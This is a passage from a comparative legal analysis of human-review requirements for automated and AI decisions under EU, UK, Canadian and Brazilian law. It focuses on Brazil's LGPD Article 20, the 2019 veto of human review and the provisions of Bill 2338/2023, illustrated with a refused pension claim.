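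Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed with a database, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is prior approval, and it is the only place where Article 14 requires people to check individual results. The word "separately" matters because an official who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match may sign without judging it independently. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are probably the main government uses of the technology. Washington State, by comparison, lets its agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review", as Green notes,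 wording that does not set a number of reviewers.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for listed uses, including benefits, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but makers and public authorities must ensure that systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The exemption applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy, so it could cover a product that an agency buys in 2028 if the maker sold the first copy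 in 2027 and has not changed the design.

The same regulation weakened a more general training duty. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, so the change matters more for everyone else who works with the output.

Member states set the penalties for breaches and decide to what extent public bodies can be fined. Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. A complaint may lead to an investigation of the system, but it is not an appeal against the refusal. The authority will also have to decide what counts as compliance. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance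 with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that version's Article 22. The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can declare, in regulations that Parliament must approve, that certain cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, so they could either rule out the mass sign-off or approve it.

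The Act put "meaningful" into the statute, but it also loosened the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The old prohibition survives mainly for sensitive data such as health records, so it still limits the automation of disability benefits. For most other decisions, an agency may let software decide alone if it offers the safeguards. The law used to protect people whether or not they asked, but the remaining protection mostly helps those who ask. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them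 without meaningful human involvement.

The agency must give the affected person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The wording on intervention is surprisingly weak. The Act requires "meaningful" human involvement before a decision falls outside the rules, but does not use that word for the intervention a claimant can request. The police may withhold the safeguards for listed reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if the suspect has not requested it. The threshold is lower still for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An unused opportunity would therefore be enough to keep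 a decision out of that category.

For now, most of the practical detail comes from the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance published for consultation on 31 March. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* summarises the draft as requiring a human to review the decision before the agency applies it to the person. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data and factors. The draft also calls for better explanations. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) reports that people must receive information about the outcome in their own case, which a general privacy notice would not provide.

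The ICO has reason to clarify meaningful human involvement, because its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement it inconsistently. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* warns employers that organisations without adequate safeguards already risk enforcement action and fines.

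### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the human's role on the system's impact. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the directive, which binds federal agencies. The agency answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels, according to how serious and how reversible the effects of its decisions are. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Green, citing the 2021 version, notes that humans must also intervene during the process at those higher levels.

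This avoids some of the argument about what "solely" means, because an agency cannot lower the impact level just by adding someone to click "confirm". But the agency's own answers determine the level, so it could describe a refused pension as reversible because the claimant can appeal, even if she has nothing to live on in the meantime. An official who signs off decisions en masse can also satisfy a rule about who takes the final decision, unless other rules require the official to look at the file.

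The directive mainly imposes a staffing duty on agencies. An agency must tell people how they can challenge a decision, but the directive gives them no separate right to a human review, so they depend on existing appeals and the courts. An agency that breaks the rules faces mostly administrative consequences within the government, a weaker deterrent than a fine from an outside regulator. However, the Treasury Board can revise its directive more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

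### Which conditions the texts include

The table compares the European and British texts condition by condition. For the UK, it uses the four requirements in the ICO's draft, because the Act has no list.

| Condition | European guidelines on Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | ICO draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
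| Access to the file and the system's grounds | All relevant data | Help with interpreting the output, but no mention of the person's file | Relevant data and factors |
| Enough time | No | Perhaps, as "necessary support" | No |
| Independence from the first decision | No | Only the two-person rule for biometric identification | No |
| The reviewer's own reasons | No | No | No |

The gaps are partly understandable, because agencies can easily document authority and training, while time and independence require more staff. Lawmakers are also reluctant to set an agency's caseloads. But the omissions make bad reviews harder to prove. Under any of these texts, a regulator who objects to the mass sign-off has to argue that the official did not really consider the data. If there were a rule on review time, the regulator could begin with the 96 seconds.

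## Brazilian law in force

Brazil's general rule on automated decisions contains none of the six conditions of a real review. It does not require the reviewer to be human. Congress wrote that requirement into the law in 2018, but a presidential decree removed it. Congress added it again in 2019, but it was vetoed, and the veto survived by one vote in the Senate.

### How Article 20 lost its human reviewer

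Article 20 of the general data protection law (LGPD) of August 2018 originally let people request review "by a natural person" of decisions that software alone had made with their personal data and that affected their interests. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or an agency. The law applies to public bodies as well as firms (Presidência da República, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018*, 2018, Article 1), so under the original wording INSS would have needed an official to answer a request from Josélia de Brito.

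That version never applied, because it was amended before the LGPD's main rules took effect in September 2020. On 27 December 2018, days before leaving office, President Michel Temer issued Provisional Measure 869. A provisional measure has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress converts it into ordinary law within a few months. Temer's measure created the data protection authority, the ANPD. It also deleted the words "by a natural person" from Article 20 and left the rest of the right in place.

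When Congress converted the measure into law, it added a third paragraph that would have required a natural person to carry out the review, as provided in ANPD regulations. Those regulations were to take account of an organisation's nature and size or the volume of its data processing. This was more flexible than the 2018 wording because the ANPD could have asked less of a two-person start-up than of a bank or INSS. It is unclear whether the ANPD could have exempted anyone.

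President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph on 8 July 2019 and signed most of the rest as Law 13.853. The ministries of the economy and of science, the Central Bank and the CGU, the federal controller, had all recommended the veto. The Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019) gives two reasons for it. The first is that human review of "any and every" solely automated decision would make the business plans of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable. The second is that it would interfere with how financial institutions assess credit risk, which would hurt the supply and price of credit and in turn affect inflation and monetary policy.

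The message contains no figures for any of this. It also overstates the duty somewhat, because human review would have been required only when someone requested it, and the ANPD could have adjusted the requirement. The concern about cost still had some basis, since a lender that refuses thousands of applications a day can't know in advance how many people will request a review.

The bigger weakness is that every reason given for vetoing human review concerns private business, mostly lending. None explains why someone who is refused a pension should have no right to a human reviewer. Bolsonaro did consider social security elsewhere in the same message, where he vetoed a restriction on data sharing partly because INSS relies on databases fed by other public bodies to recognise people's entitlements. He therefore protected the data flows that make automatic benefit decisions possible while removing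 the right to have a person review those decisions.

### One vote short in the Senate

To override the veto, Congress needed the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators. It normally votes on many vetoes at once with a single ballot paper, but parties can pull out an item for a separate vote. Congresso Nacional's *Resultado geral da apuração da cédula* (2019) lists the Article 20 paragraph as one of those items. The separate vote took place on the evening of 2 October 2019, and the official transcript, Congresso Nacional's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2019), records the result:

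| House | To keep the veto | To reject it | Needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Deputies | 163 | 261 | 257 |
| Senate | 15 | 40 | 41 |

Because the threshold for overriding a veto is based on all 81 senators, an absence had the same effect as a vote to keep the veto. Seventy senators took part in the ballot that Congress counted at 19:31 that evening, but only 55 voted on Article 20, less than an hour and a half later judging by the transcript. The president of the Senate had staff telephone the party leaders, and Senator Rodrigo Cunha asked him to keep the vote open so that more colleagues could arrive and override the veto.

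While the vote was open, the MDB party switched from supporting the veto to opposing it after its leader, Eduardo Braga, said that citizens needed an individual responsible for their complaint. The Democrats also stopped backing the veto and let their senators vote as they liked. The government still wanted to keep it.

Supporters of human review spent much of the debate arguing that it would cost little. Deputy Celso Russomanno told colleagues that the government had been misled into thinking firms would have to hire thousands of people. He said the reviewer would only correct wrongly entered data, and that one person could do it, even the owner of a start-up. That description fits de Brito's case almost exactly, but the paragraph itself was broader and covered review of the decision. Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro argued instead from responsibility. If a system misuses someone's data, he said,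 the head of the institution will have to answer for it, so it is not unreasonable to have a human look at the complaint.

Congress did reject other Bolsonaro vetoes, five of nine on 24 September 2019, according to *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), a news item from Serpro, the federal government's IT company. Those votes restored the ANPD's power to suspend or prohibit data processing, including by public bodies. The presidency had opposed this power partly because using it could interrupt public services. The ANPD can therefore suspend or prohibit data processing by an agency like INSS, although it cannot fine the agency.

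### What Article 20 still gives

A person can still ask for review of a solely automated decision that affects her interests. The article expressly includes decisions that define her personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of her personality. It does not specify who conducts the review, how soon it must happen, or whether the decision stays in effect in the meantime.

Maranhão and a co-author argue that the LGPD's wording on automated decisions sets it apart from EU law. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 20 of the LGPD does not prohibit automated decisions, so a Brazilian agency needs no exception before it lets software turn people down. But Article 20 has a lower threshold. A decision only has to affect someone's interests, so an automatic underpayment of a few reais a month should qualify without anyone having to show that it is serious.

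The article refers to "automated processing" and not to AI, so de Brito could have used it whatever kind of software refused her. It mostly does not apply to the police, because the LGPD exempts processing done solely for public security, national defence, state security or criminal investigation.

The first paragraph of Article 20 also requires the organisation to give, on request, clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to trade and industrial secrets. The secrecy exception should seldom matter for a statutory benefit. The conditions for a rural pension, for example, are in the law, and Dataprev, which built the app, is a state company. An agency that buys a fraud score from a private supplier could rely on the exception more, but the administrative procedure act of 1999 separately requires agencies to give reasons and has no exception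 to that duty for trade secrets.

If an organisation withholds the information on grounds of secrecy, the second paragraph allows but does not require the ANPD to audit the processing for discriminatory aspects. Such an audit would miss many ordinary errors. The wrong entry in de Brito's record, for example, doesn't show that the system discriminates against women, though an audit might find a pattern if the same thing happened to many women.

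### Whether a machine may review a machine

After the veto was upheld, Serpro told readers that another machine could now carry out the review. The legal case for this is fairly strong, because the 2018 text specified review by a natural person, a later measure deleted those words, and an attempt to restore them failed. A court that read them back into Article 20 would give claimants a right that the veto had denied them.

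The opposing argument rests on the word "review". If INSS had answered de Brito by running the same program on the same record, it would be hard to call that a review, since nothing she said could have changed the result. Some contributors to an ANPD consultation took a middle position, arguing that the LGPD allows a machine to do the review, but that the reviewer, human or machine, must analyse the person's arguments.

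On that view, a second program might have helped de Brito if it compared the database entry with her identity document. It could have done better than an official who saw only the first program's output. But it would have to be able to read the evidence she sent and change the record or the decision. Software built to look for one kind of conflict would not help the 11-year-old whose representative misunderstood a question, unless its designers had thought of that mistake too.

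Supporters of restoring human review did not trust agencies and firms to build careful systems. A coalition of civil-society groups asked Congress to reverse at least three of the nine vetoes, including the one on human review, according to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*. The groups said the vetoes disregarded two years of negotiation among legislators, business and civil society. Sardinha, in a law journal article, weighs the risk that unfair and discriminatory decisions will persist against the risk that a human-review rule will discourage people from starting digital businesses.

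That second danger hardly applies to a benefits agency. For public bodies, the better argument for a human reviewer probably lies outside the LGPD. The 1999 act requires a responsible authority to sign, and it gives the authority that made a decision five days to reconsider it before passing an appeal to a superior. Those rules imply that a person can reconsider the decision, but they don't say so explicitly, and an agency could argue that the official in charge of the software has made every decision it produces. Bill 2338/2023 would settle part of the dispute by restoring human review for high-risk AI systems.

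### The ANPD's consultation

The ANPD could narrow the dispute by saying what it considers an adequate review. As a first step, it consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, asking 15 questions about AI and personal data. Technical Note 12/2025, published on 15 May, summarises the answers (ANPD, 2025). The 124 contributions came from individuals (50%), companies (25%), non-profit organisations (22%) and public institutions (3%). Only about four public institutions took part, so the note is a poor guide to what agencies think they could manage.

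The tenth question was about what Article 20 requires. Contributors broadly agreed that a qualified person should be able to review a decision, and that the article still applies when a human merely endorses the algorithm's result. They wanted the reviewer to be able to consider all the available inputs and outputs, which is similar to the European guidelines' requirement to consider all relevant data. On the contributors' reading, the mass sign-off would still count as solely automated. Most also accepted that a threat to someone's rights is enough to trigger the article, without proof of a violation.

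Contributors disagreed about whether human review is compulsory. Opponents pointed to its cost and the difficulty of fitting people into processes that companies had designed to run without them. They also argued that human reviewers have their own biases, including a tendency to trust the automated result. Others considered human review essential for catching discrimination and error. Some contributors would limit review to high-risk decisions with legal or similar effects, while others replied that Article 20 has no such limit, which seems right based on its wording.

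Two of the narrower proposals would greatly affect benefit claimants. One contributor argued that a decision that only feeds into a wider assessment should not count as automated, which is close to SCHUFA's unsuccessful defence in Europe. This would exclude most fraud flags and risk scores from the article. Another wanted people to show that the decision had affected their interests before they could ask for review, which someone with a hidden risk score could not do, though a pensioner refused a benefit easily could.

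The note takes no side, and under the ANPD's rules such a consultation does not represent the agency's final position. As Furtado says, the right is already in force, but it remains unclear how to apply it to real AI systems.

Since then the ANPD has kept Article 20 on its agenda. *Balanço Agenda Regulatória* (Machado and Vieira, 2026), the agency's progress report for the first half of 2026, includes the article in two projects of the 2025–2026 agenda, one on people's data rights and one on AI. The AI project is supposed to produce "interpretive parameters" for the article. Both projects have the highest priority, which is mainly for work carried over from the previous agenda. This suggests that the ANPD considers the subject important but is making slow progress on it. A proposal for the 2027–2028 agenda is already in preparation (ANPD, 2026).

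Enforcement could begin before the law's interpretation is settled. In Technical Note 54/2025, ANPD (2025) proposed data rights, AI and the handling of personal data by public bodies as enforcement themes for 2026 and 2027. Claimants would learn more from a single ANPD decision about an agency that reviewed its refusals by rerunning the automated process than they did from the consultation.

### Rules for the courts and INSS

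The general law has no rules about the reviewer, but some public bodies have their own, and the courts have the firmest. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the judiciary, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. It forbids courts to use AI systems whose results a person cannot review, or that leave users wholly dependent on their proposals. Judges may use generative models to help draft, but may not let a model decide a case on its own, and they remain fully responsible for their rulings.

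This is a form of prior approval, and its weak point is that judges may choose whether to disclose in a ruling that a generative model helped write it, although the court's internal system must record the use. A judge who signed drafts in bulk would break the resolution, but the losing party might never learn they had grounds to complain. This is a practical concern because nearly all courts now use some AI.

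INSS regulates its automated processing of claims through internal acts such as Ordinance 1.087 of 2022. An ordinance (*portaria*) binds officials, but the body that issued it can change it without congressional approval. INSS's rules on giving reasons help claimants, but they have not introduced review by an official before the software refuses a claim.

The most important recent limit on INSS is the Superior Court of Justice's September 2026 ruling on incomplete evidence. The ruling gives claimants another chance to be heard before a refusal, but it does not require that a person hear them. Software could both send the request for documents and process the reply.

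### The CGU's rules for itself

In December 2026, the CGU, which had recommended the veto in 2019, adopted a human oversight rule for its own work. *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas* (Queiroz, 2026) describes Ordinance 303, which the CGU's executive secretary signed on 2 December and the official gazette published two days later. The ordinance requires the CGU's AI tools to support officials and operate under "effective human supervision". Officials must review the results, and how closely they do so depends on the context, impact and risk.

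Under Article 6 of the ordinance, an official who uses AI remains personally responsible for the act and must give his or her own reasons for the decision. On this point the ordinance goes further than the European and British texts. If the CGU takes this seriously, an auditor who accuses a company would have to say what the company did, and could not justify the accusation by pointing to a score.

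Review in proportion to risk is sensible for the CGU, which uses AI for everything from sorting documents to investigating civil servants. But it means the CGU judges the risk of its own tools. It may consider a program that cross-checks records low-risk, so a match could start an investigation after only a light review.

The CGU must bring tools already in use or in development into line with the ordinance within 180 days, by around the start of June 2027. The ordinance also requires the CGU to inform users, where possible, when they are dealing with AI, and to keep data and other inputs traceable so that auditors can check the results. These rules don't bind INSS or any other agency, so a person whose benefit claim fails can't rely on them.

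Ordinance 303 followed an audit in which the CGU criticised other federal bodies. On 24 November, Nogueira (2026) reported in *CGU cobra regras obrigatórias e transparência para uso de inteligência artificial no governo federal* that the auditors had found weak rules on AI that varied from one body to another. The CGU called for binding rules and more transparency. The government's digital secretariat answered that it was already preparing a single policy.

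That month the TCU, the audit court, was working on a broader national commitment on ethical limits and data protection, which was expected to come out of a meeting of the three branches of government (Jornal de Brasília, *TCU reúne Três Poderes para fechar regras de uso da IA no serviço público*, 2026). Such a commitment can push agencies to write better rules, but claimants could not enforce it unless a law or a binding regulation followed.

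### What a citizen can demand today

Someone in de Brito's position can make several demands at once, but for most of them the law does not guarantee a human response. Article 18 of the LGPD also gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected. For a wrongly recorded sex, this may be more useful than Article 20, because correcting the record addresses the cause of the refusal.

| Demand | Legal basis | Must a person respond? |
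|---|---|---|
| Review of a solely automated decision | LGPD, Article 20 | Not expressly |
| The criteria and procedures behind it | LGPD, Article 20 | Not expressly |
| Correction of a wrong record | LGPD, Article 18 | Not expressly |
| The reasons for the refusal | Administrative procedure act of 1999 | Not expressly |
| A chance to complete the evidence before INSS refuses a claim fit for analysis | Superior Court of Justice ruling of 2026 | Not expressly |
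| A new decision by the appeals council | Social security law | Yes, the council's members |
| A court ruling | Constitution | Yes, a judge |

Correcting the record does not automatically reverse the refusal, so she should ask for both the correction and a reversal. She should also ask expressly for a human reviewer. INSS can decline that request, but the LGPD does not prevent it from agreeing, and if it declines in writing, she could show the response to the ANPD or a judge.

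The LGPD leaves the deadlines and procedures for requests to public bodies to other statutes, including the 1999 administrative procedure act and the access to information law. If an agency ignores a pension applicant's request, she can petition the ANPD, which can order the agency to respect her rights but does not award pensions. She still has to get the pension from INSS, the appeals council or a court.

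## The Brazilian bills

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give people like Josélia de Brito a human decision-maker or reviewer. Their bills range from a ban on AI deciding anything by itself to a right to human review only for a list of sensitive uses. None of them is law. The most advanced is Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate approved in December 2024 and the Chamber of Deputies has not yet voted on.

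### Bill 5.051/2019

Bill 5.051, which Senator Styvenson Valentim introduced in September 2019, is the strictest proposal and one of the oldest. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* lists it among at least four AI bills that were before the Senate in 2023. Under Article 4, AI systems would always be auxiliary to human decision-making. Human supervision would have to suit the type, seriousness and implications of the decision, and the supervisor would be liable for any damage.

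This amounts to prior human approval for every AI decision, whether or not anyone asks for it. Under the bill, INSS could not have let AI grant or refuse de Brito's claim on its own. The ban on automatic grants would probably hurt claimants, since automatic grants pay people quickly and few want to contest them. The bill also sets no minimum standard for the human check, so an official could sign 300 prepared refusals a day and the software would still formally be auxiliary. A claimant could argue that such supervision does not match the seriousness of losing a pension, and a judge would have to decide.

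Liability gives the supervisor a reason to look at the file, but it is unclear whether the supervisor under Valentim's bill would be the official who signs or the agency that employs her. Brazil's constitution already makes the state pay for harm its agents cause, and lets it recover the money from an agent only in cases of intent or fault. Making officials pay directly would conflict with that rule, while making the agency pay would add little to what a pensioner can already claim in court.

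Bill 266/2024, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, contains a narrower version of the same idea. According to a rapporteur's summary for the Senate, it deals with AI that assists doctors, lawyers and judges. Neither bill became the basis of the Senate's text.

### Bill 2338/2023 as introduced

The Senate instead worked from a bill by its then president, Rodrigo Pacheco, which drew on a 2022 draft by a commission of jurists. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) let AI make decisions but gave the people affected rights against it.

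Article 9 gave affected people the right to contest, and request a review of, any decision, recommendation or prediction that had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. Article 10 let them ask for human intervention or review on the same condition. Neither article contained the word "solely", so a claimant could have asked for human review of a risk score even if an official took the final decision, and an agency could not have avoided review by adding someone to click "confirm". The two articles went well beyond Article 20 of the LGPD, which is limited to solely automated decisions and no longer guarantees a human reviewer.

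Under Article 9, people could also have incomplete, inaccurate or outdated data corrected. They could contest inferences that rested on unsuitable data or statistically unreliable methods, or that did not properly consider their individual characteristics. De Brito would have had a strong case, since the system had her sex wrong. Under Article 8, she could have asked which data the system used, where they came from and how they affected the outcome. The agency would have had 15 days to answer, extendable once by another 15.

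The only exception to the right to human review was for cases where such review was demonstrably impossible. The organisation then had to re-examine the decision by other effective means, taking the person's arguments into account, and repair any damage. "Impossible" is a demanding standard, and high cost alone should not meet it. It is hard to think of a benefit claim that no human could re-examine, since officials decided such claims long before the software existed. But Article 5, which listed the rights in general terms, described human participation as depending on the context and the state of technology. An agency that wanted to avoid human review would probably have relied on that wording.

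Article 11 was stricter and required prior human approval in the most dangerous cases. If a decision had effects that were irreversible or hard to reverse, or could endanger someone's life or physical integrity, humans had to be significantly involved and make the final decision. Whether this covered a refused pension is debatable. INSS can pay arrears later, but they don't reverse the harm to someone who has gone months without medicine.

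The bill added further duties for high-risk systems, which under Article 17 included those that assess eligibility for public assistance and social security. Campos Thomaz Advogados' *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23* (2023), a law firm's English translation, shows how closely Article 20 followed the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight. Supervisors had to be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the results correctly, ignore or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 21 then required public bodies to:

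- hold a public consultation and hearing before using the system
- record who used it, in which situation and for what purpose
- use data that were accurate, relevant and up to date
- guarantee human explanation and review by the competent public official.

The duty to use accurate data might have helped de Brito more than the right to a reviewer, because it applies before the software refuses anyone. But it is hard to meet in full, because INSS uses databases that other bodies maintain.

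The bill made the supplier or operator of the system liable for damage, without proof of fault if the system was high-risk. This avoids the uncertainty in Valentim's bill over who counts as the supervisor. Under Article 36, an authority could also impose fines of up to 50 million reais per infraction or suspend a system. But the bill set no minimum time for a review and did not require separate written reasons or a reviewer from outside the team that had made the decision.

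### What the Senate changed

The Senate's temporary committee on AI considered Pacheco's bill together with others. The agenda for the committee's 16th meeting, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), lists Bill 21/2020 from the Chamber among these bills. The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, rewrote the text several times. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), senators proposed nearly 200 amendments before the plenary approved the bill on 10 December.

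Article 5 of the text the Senate passed gives everyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with one, to privacy and data protection, and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. Article 6 gives the rights to explanation, challenge and human review only to people affected by high-risk systems. Benefit claimants keep these rights because Article 14 still lists eligibility for assistance and social security as a high-risk use. People turned down by an unlisted system do not have these rights, which Pacheco's bill would have given them.

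Pacheco's list of high-risk uses included credit scoring, but the Senate's list does not expressly include it. President Bolsonaro vetoed human review in 2019 largely over concerns about credit, so the omission removes much of the conflict that led to the veto. Article 14 could still cover a lender if its service counts as "essential", and regulation can add new uses to the list.

Article 6 lets affected people challenge decisions, recommendations and predictions, and request a review of them. The separate right to *human* review refers only to decisions, and organisations must take account of context, risk and the state of technology in providing it. A pensioner flagged for possible fraud could therefore demand a review of the flag, but would have a weaker claim to a human reviewer. This partly revives the argument about whether a machine may review another machine's output.

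The qualifier might affect only how thorough the review is, so that a wrongly recorded sex gets a few minutes and a disputed disability gets an hour, or it might decide whether a human reviews the case at all. Under the second reading, an agency could argue that its context is hundreds of thousands of refusals, that each one carries little risk because claimants can appeal, and that its software is now more accurate than its staff. The first reading fits better with the word "right", and Article 6 also requires high-risk operators always to take effective and proportionate measures. Still, the Senate's wording lets an agency argue from its circumstances, whereas Pacheco's exception required it to prove that human review was impossible.

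The Senate also loosened the duty to supervise. Article 8 would let supervisors understand, interpret, decide and intervene, but leaves the detail to regulation. It drops the explicit references to automation bias and to reversing a result. It also waives supervision that is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as the organisation adopts effective alternatives. Pacheco's text had an impossibility exception for individual review but none for supervision, and it did not mention effort.

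Article 11 of the original bill has no equivalent among the Senate's rights. Under the new Article 8, supervisors would give priority to managing irreversible impacts, but a human would not have to make the final decision. The Senate made a similar change to the rules on facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places. Pacheco wanted the responsible official to review a match before anyone acted against the person identified. The Senate kept the review but did not specify when it must happen, so police might arrest someone first and check the match later.

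In the rewritten bill, Article 23 still requires public bodies to guarantee human explanation and review by the competent public official, without the qualifier about context, risk and technology. It also covers companies that run public services, and the legislature and courts when they perform administrative functions. But it no longer requires a public hearing before use or the use of accurate data. Article 22 provides for common data standards so that government systems can work together. This may help officials compare records, but connected databases can also spread a wrong entry.

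The table sets out the main changes from the position of someone whose benefit claim fails.

| Matter | As introduced | Senate text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered by the right to human review | Any AI system whose output has relevant legal or significant effects (Art. 10) | High-risk systems (Art. 6) | Narrower, though benefits stay covered |
| Outputs covered | Decisions, predictions and recommendations (Art. 10) | Decisions (Art. 6) | Weaker for flags and scores |
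| Limit on human review | Demonstrable impossibility (Art. 10) | Context, risk and state of technology (Art. 6) | Vaguer |
| Irreversible effects | A human takes the final decision (Art. 11) | Supervisors give them priority (Art. 8) | Weaker |
| Time to explain a decision | 15 days, extendable once (Art. 8) | A reasonable period (Art. 7) | Left to regulation |
| Supervisors' abilities | Five, listed in detail (Art. 20) | Four, in general terms (Art. 8) | Left to regulation |
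| Assessment of a system's risk level before use | Compulsory (Art. 13) | Voluntary (Art. 12) | Weaker |
| Accurate data in public bodies' high-risk systems | Express duty (Art. 21) | Not among the public-sector duties (Art. 23) | Weaker |
| Review by a public official | Guaranteed (Art. 21) | Guaranteed (Art. 23) | Kept |
| Record of how far human supervision contributed to the results | Not required | Required of the organisation using the system (Art. 18) | Stronger |

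If INSS had to keep the new record of how much human supervision contributed to its results, an auditor could compare it with the number of claims each official signs. However, unless regulation requires figures, an agency could comply with one general description of its procedures.

### What senators and lobbies asked for

Some senators wanted firmer guarantees. Senator Humberto Costa's *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, of 5 December 2024, proposed that Article 58 guarantee human review of automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Costa argued that people can detect bias, explain a decision and handle exceptional situations that a system's designers did not foresee. He gave the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it disadvantaged women. His amendment omitted the qualifier about context and did not require workers to request a review. Dismissed workers would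 therefore have had a simpler rule than people refused a pension, although both lose an income.

Two amendments by Senator Mecias de Jesus would have loosened the bill's rules. According to the rapporteur's report to the Senado Federal, Amendment 130 would have taken automated justice systems off the high-risk list if they had human supervision. Only the high-risk rules require supervisors to have any real ability to intervene, so a court could have avoided them by appointing a nominal supervisor. The list that the Senate approved has no such exemption. Amendment 132 would have suspended the public-sector duties where they put security at risk, and Article 23 does not contain that exception either.

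According to a later report to the Senado Federal, Senator Laércio Oliveira also asked for three seats for business confederations in the SIA, the network of authorities that would regulate AI. Because the Senate left so much of human review to regulation, business representatives who cannot remove Article 6 could still use those seats to argue for long deadlines and light checks.

Gomes presented a new version of the bill on 28 November 2024, after the committee's chair had postponed the vote planned for July. According to Brasil de Fato, he thought it balanced fundamental rights with the conditions for technological development. In its study of the bill, the industry federation of Minas Gerais accepted that the lack of a specific law creates legal uncertainty, and similarly asked for clear rules that would encourage innovation while protecting fundamental rights (FIEMG, 2025). A firm with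 that view might well prefer a precise review duty to a vague one, since it could work out the cost in advance.

Civil-society groups had other priorities. *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), by the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, argued that developers must take active responsibility from the design stage, or AI would perpetuate and worsen structural discrimination. This is a better argument for public hearings and good data than for individual review, because a reviewer who corrects one refusal does not change a design that disadvantages a whole group. In May 2024 the consumer institute Idec, writing as a defender of consumers' interests in general, also sent detailed comments to the rapporteur, Gomes (Idec 2024). The Senate later left both the hearings and the data duty out of Article 23.

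Brasil de Fato attributes the committee's approval on 5 December to a deal between government and opposition over passages on disinformation and the integrity of information. Human review was not the deal's main subject. Gomes removed some of the disputed wording, and the committee approved the bill without a recorded vote, so the vote does not show which senators supported human review and which merely accepted it as part of the package.

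### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent Bill 2338/2023 to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023). Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, set up a special committee in April (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and training organisation that tracked them.

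The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, urged Congress in 2019 to override the veto on human review. This gives supporters of human review some reason for hope, but he now needs a text that a majority of deputies and the Senate will accept.

The committee also received written comments on the bill, including Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (September 2025). The committee's timetable, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), gave Ribeiro until 25 November to finish his report and the committee until the end of the year to debate and vote, but the committee missed that target.

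In December 2025 the government proposed its own bill. Under the constitution, only the president can propose laws on the organisation of the executive, which is probably why the government did not simply rely on the Senate's chapter about regulators. According to Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), the new bill creates the SIA and complements Bill 2338. An opinion article in the same newspaper warned that Bill 2338 might damage the predictability it is meant to provide if the Chamber left it unchanged.

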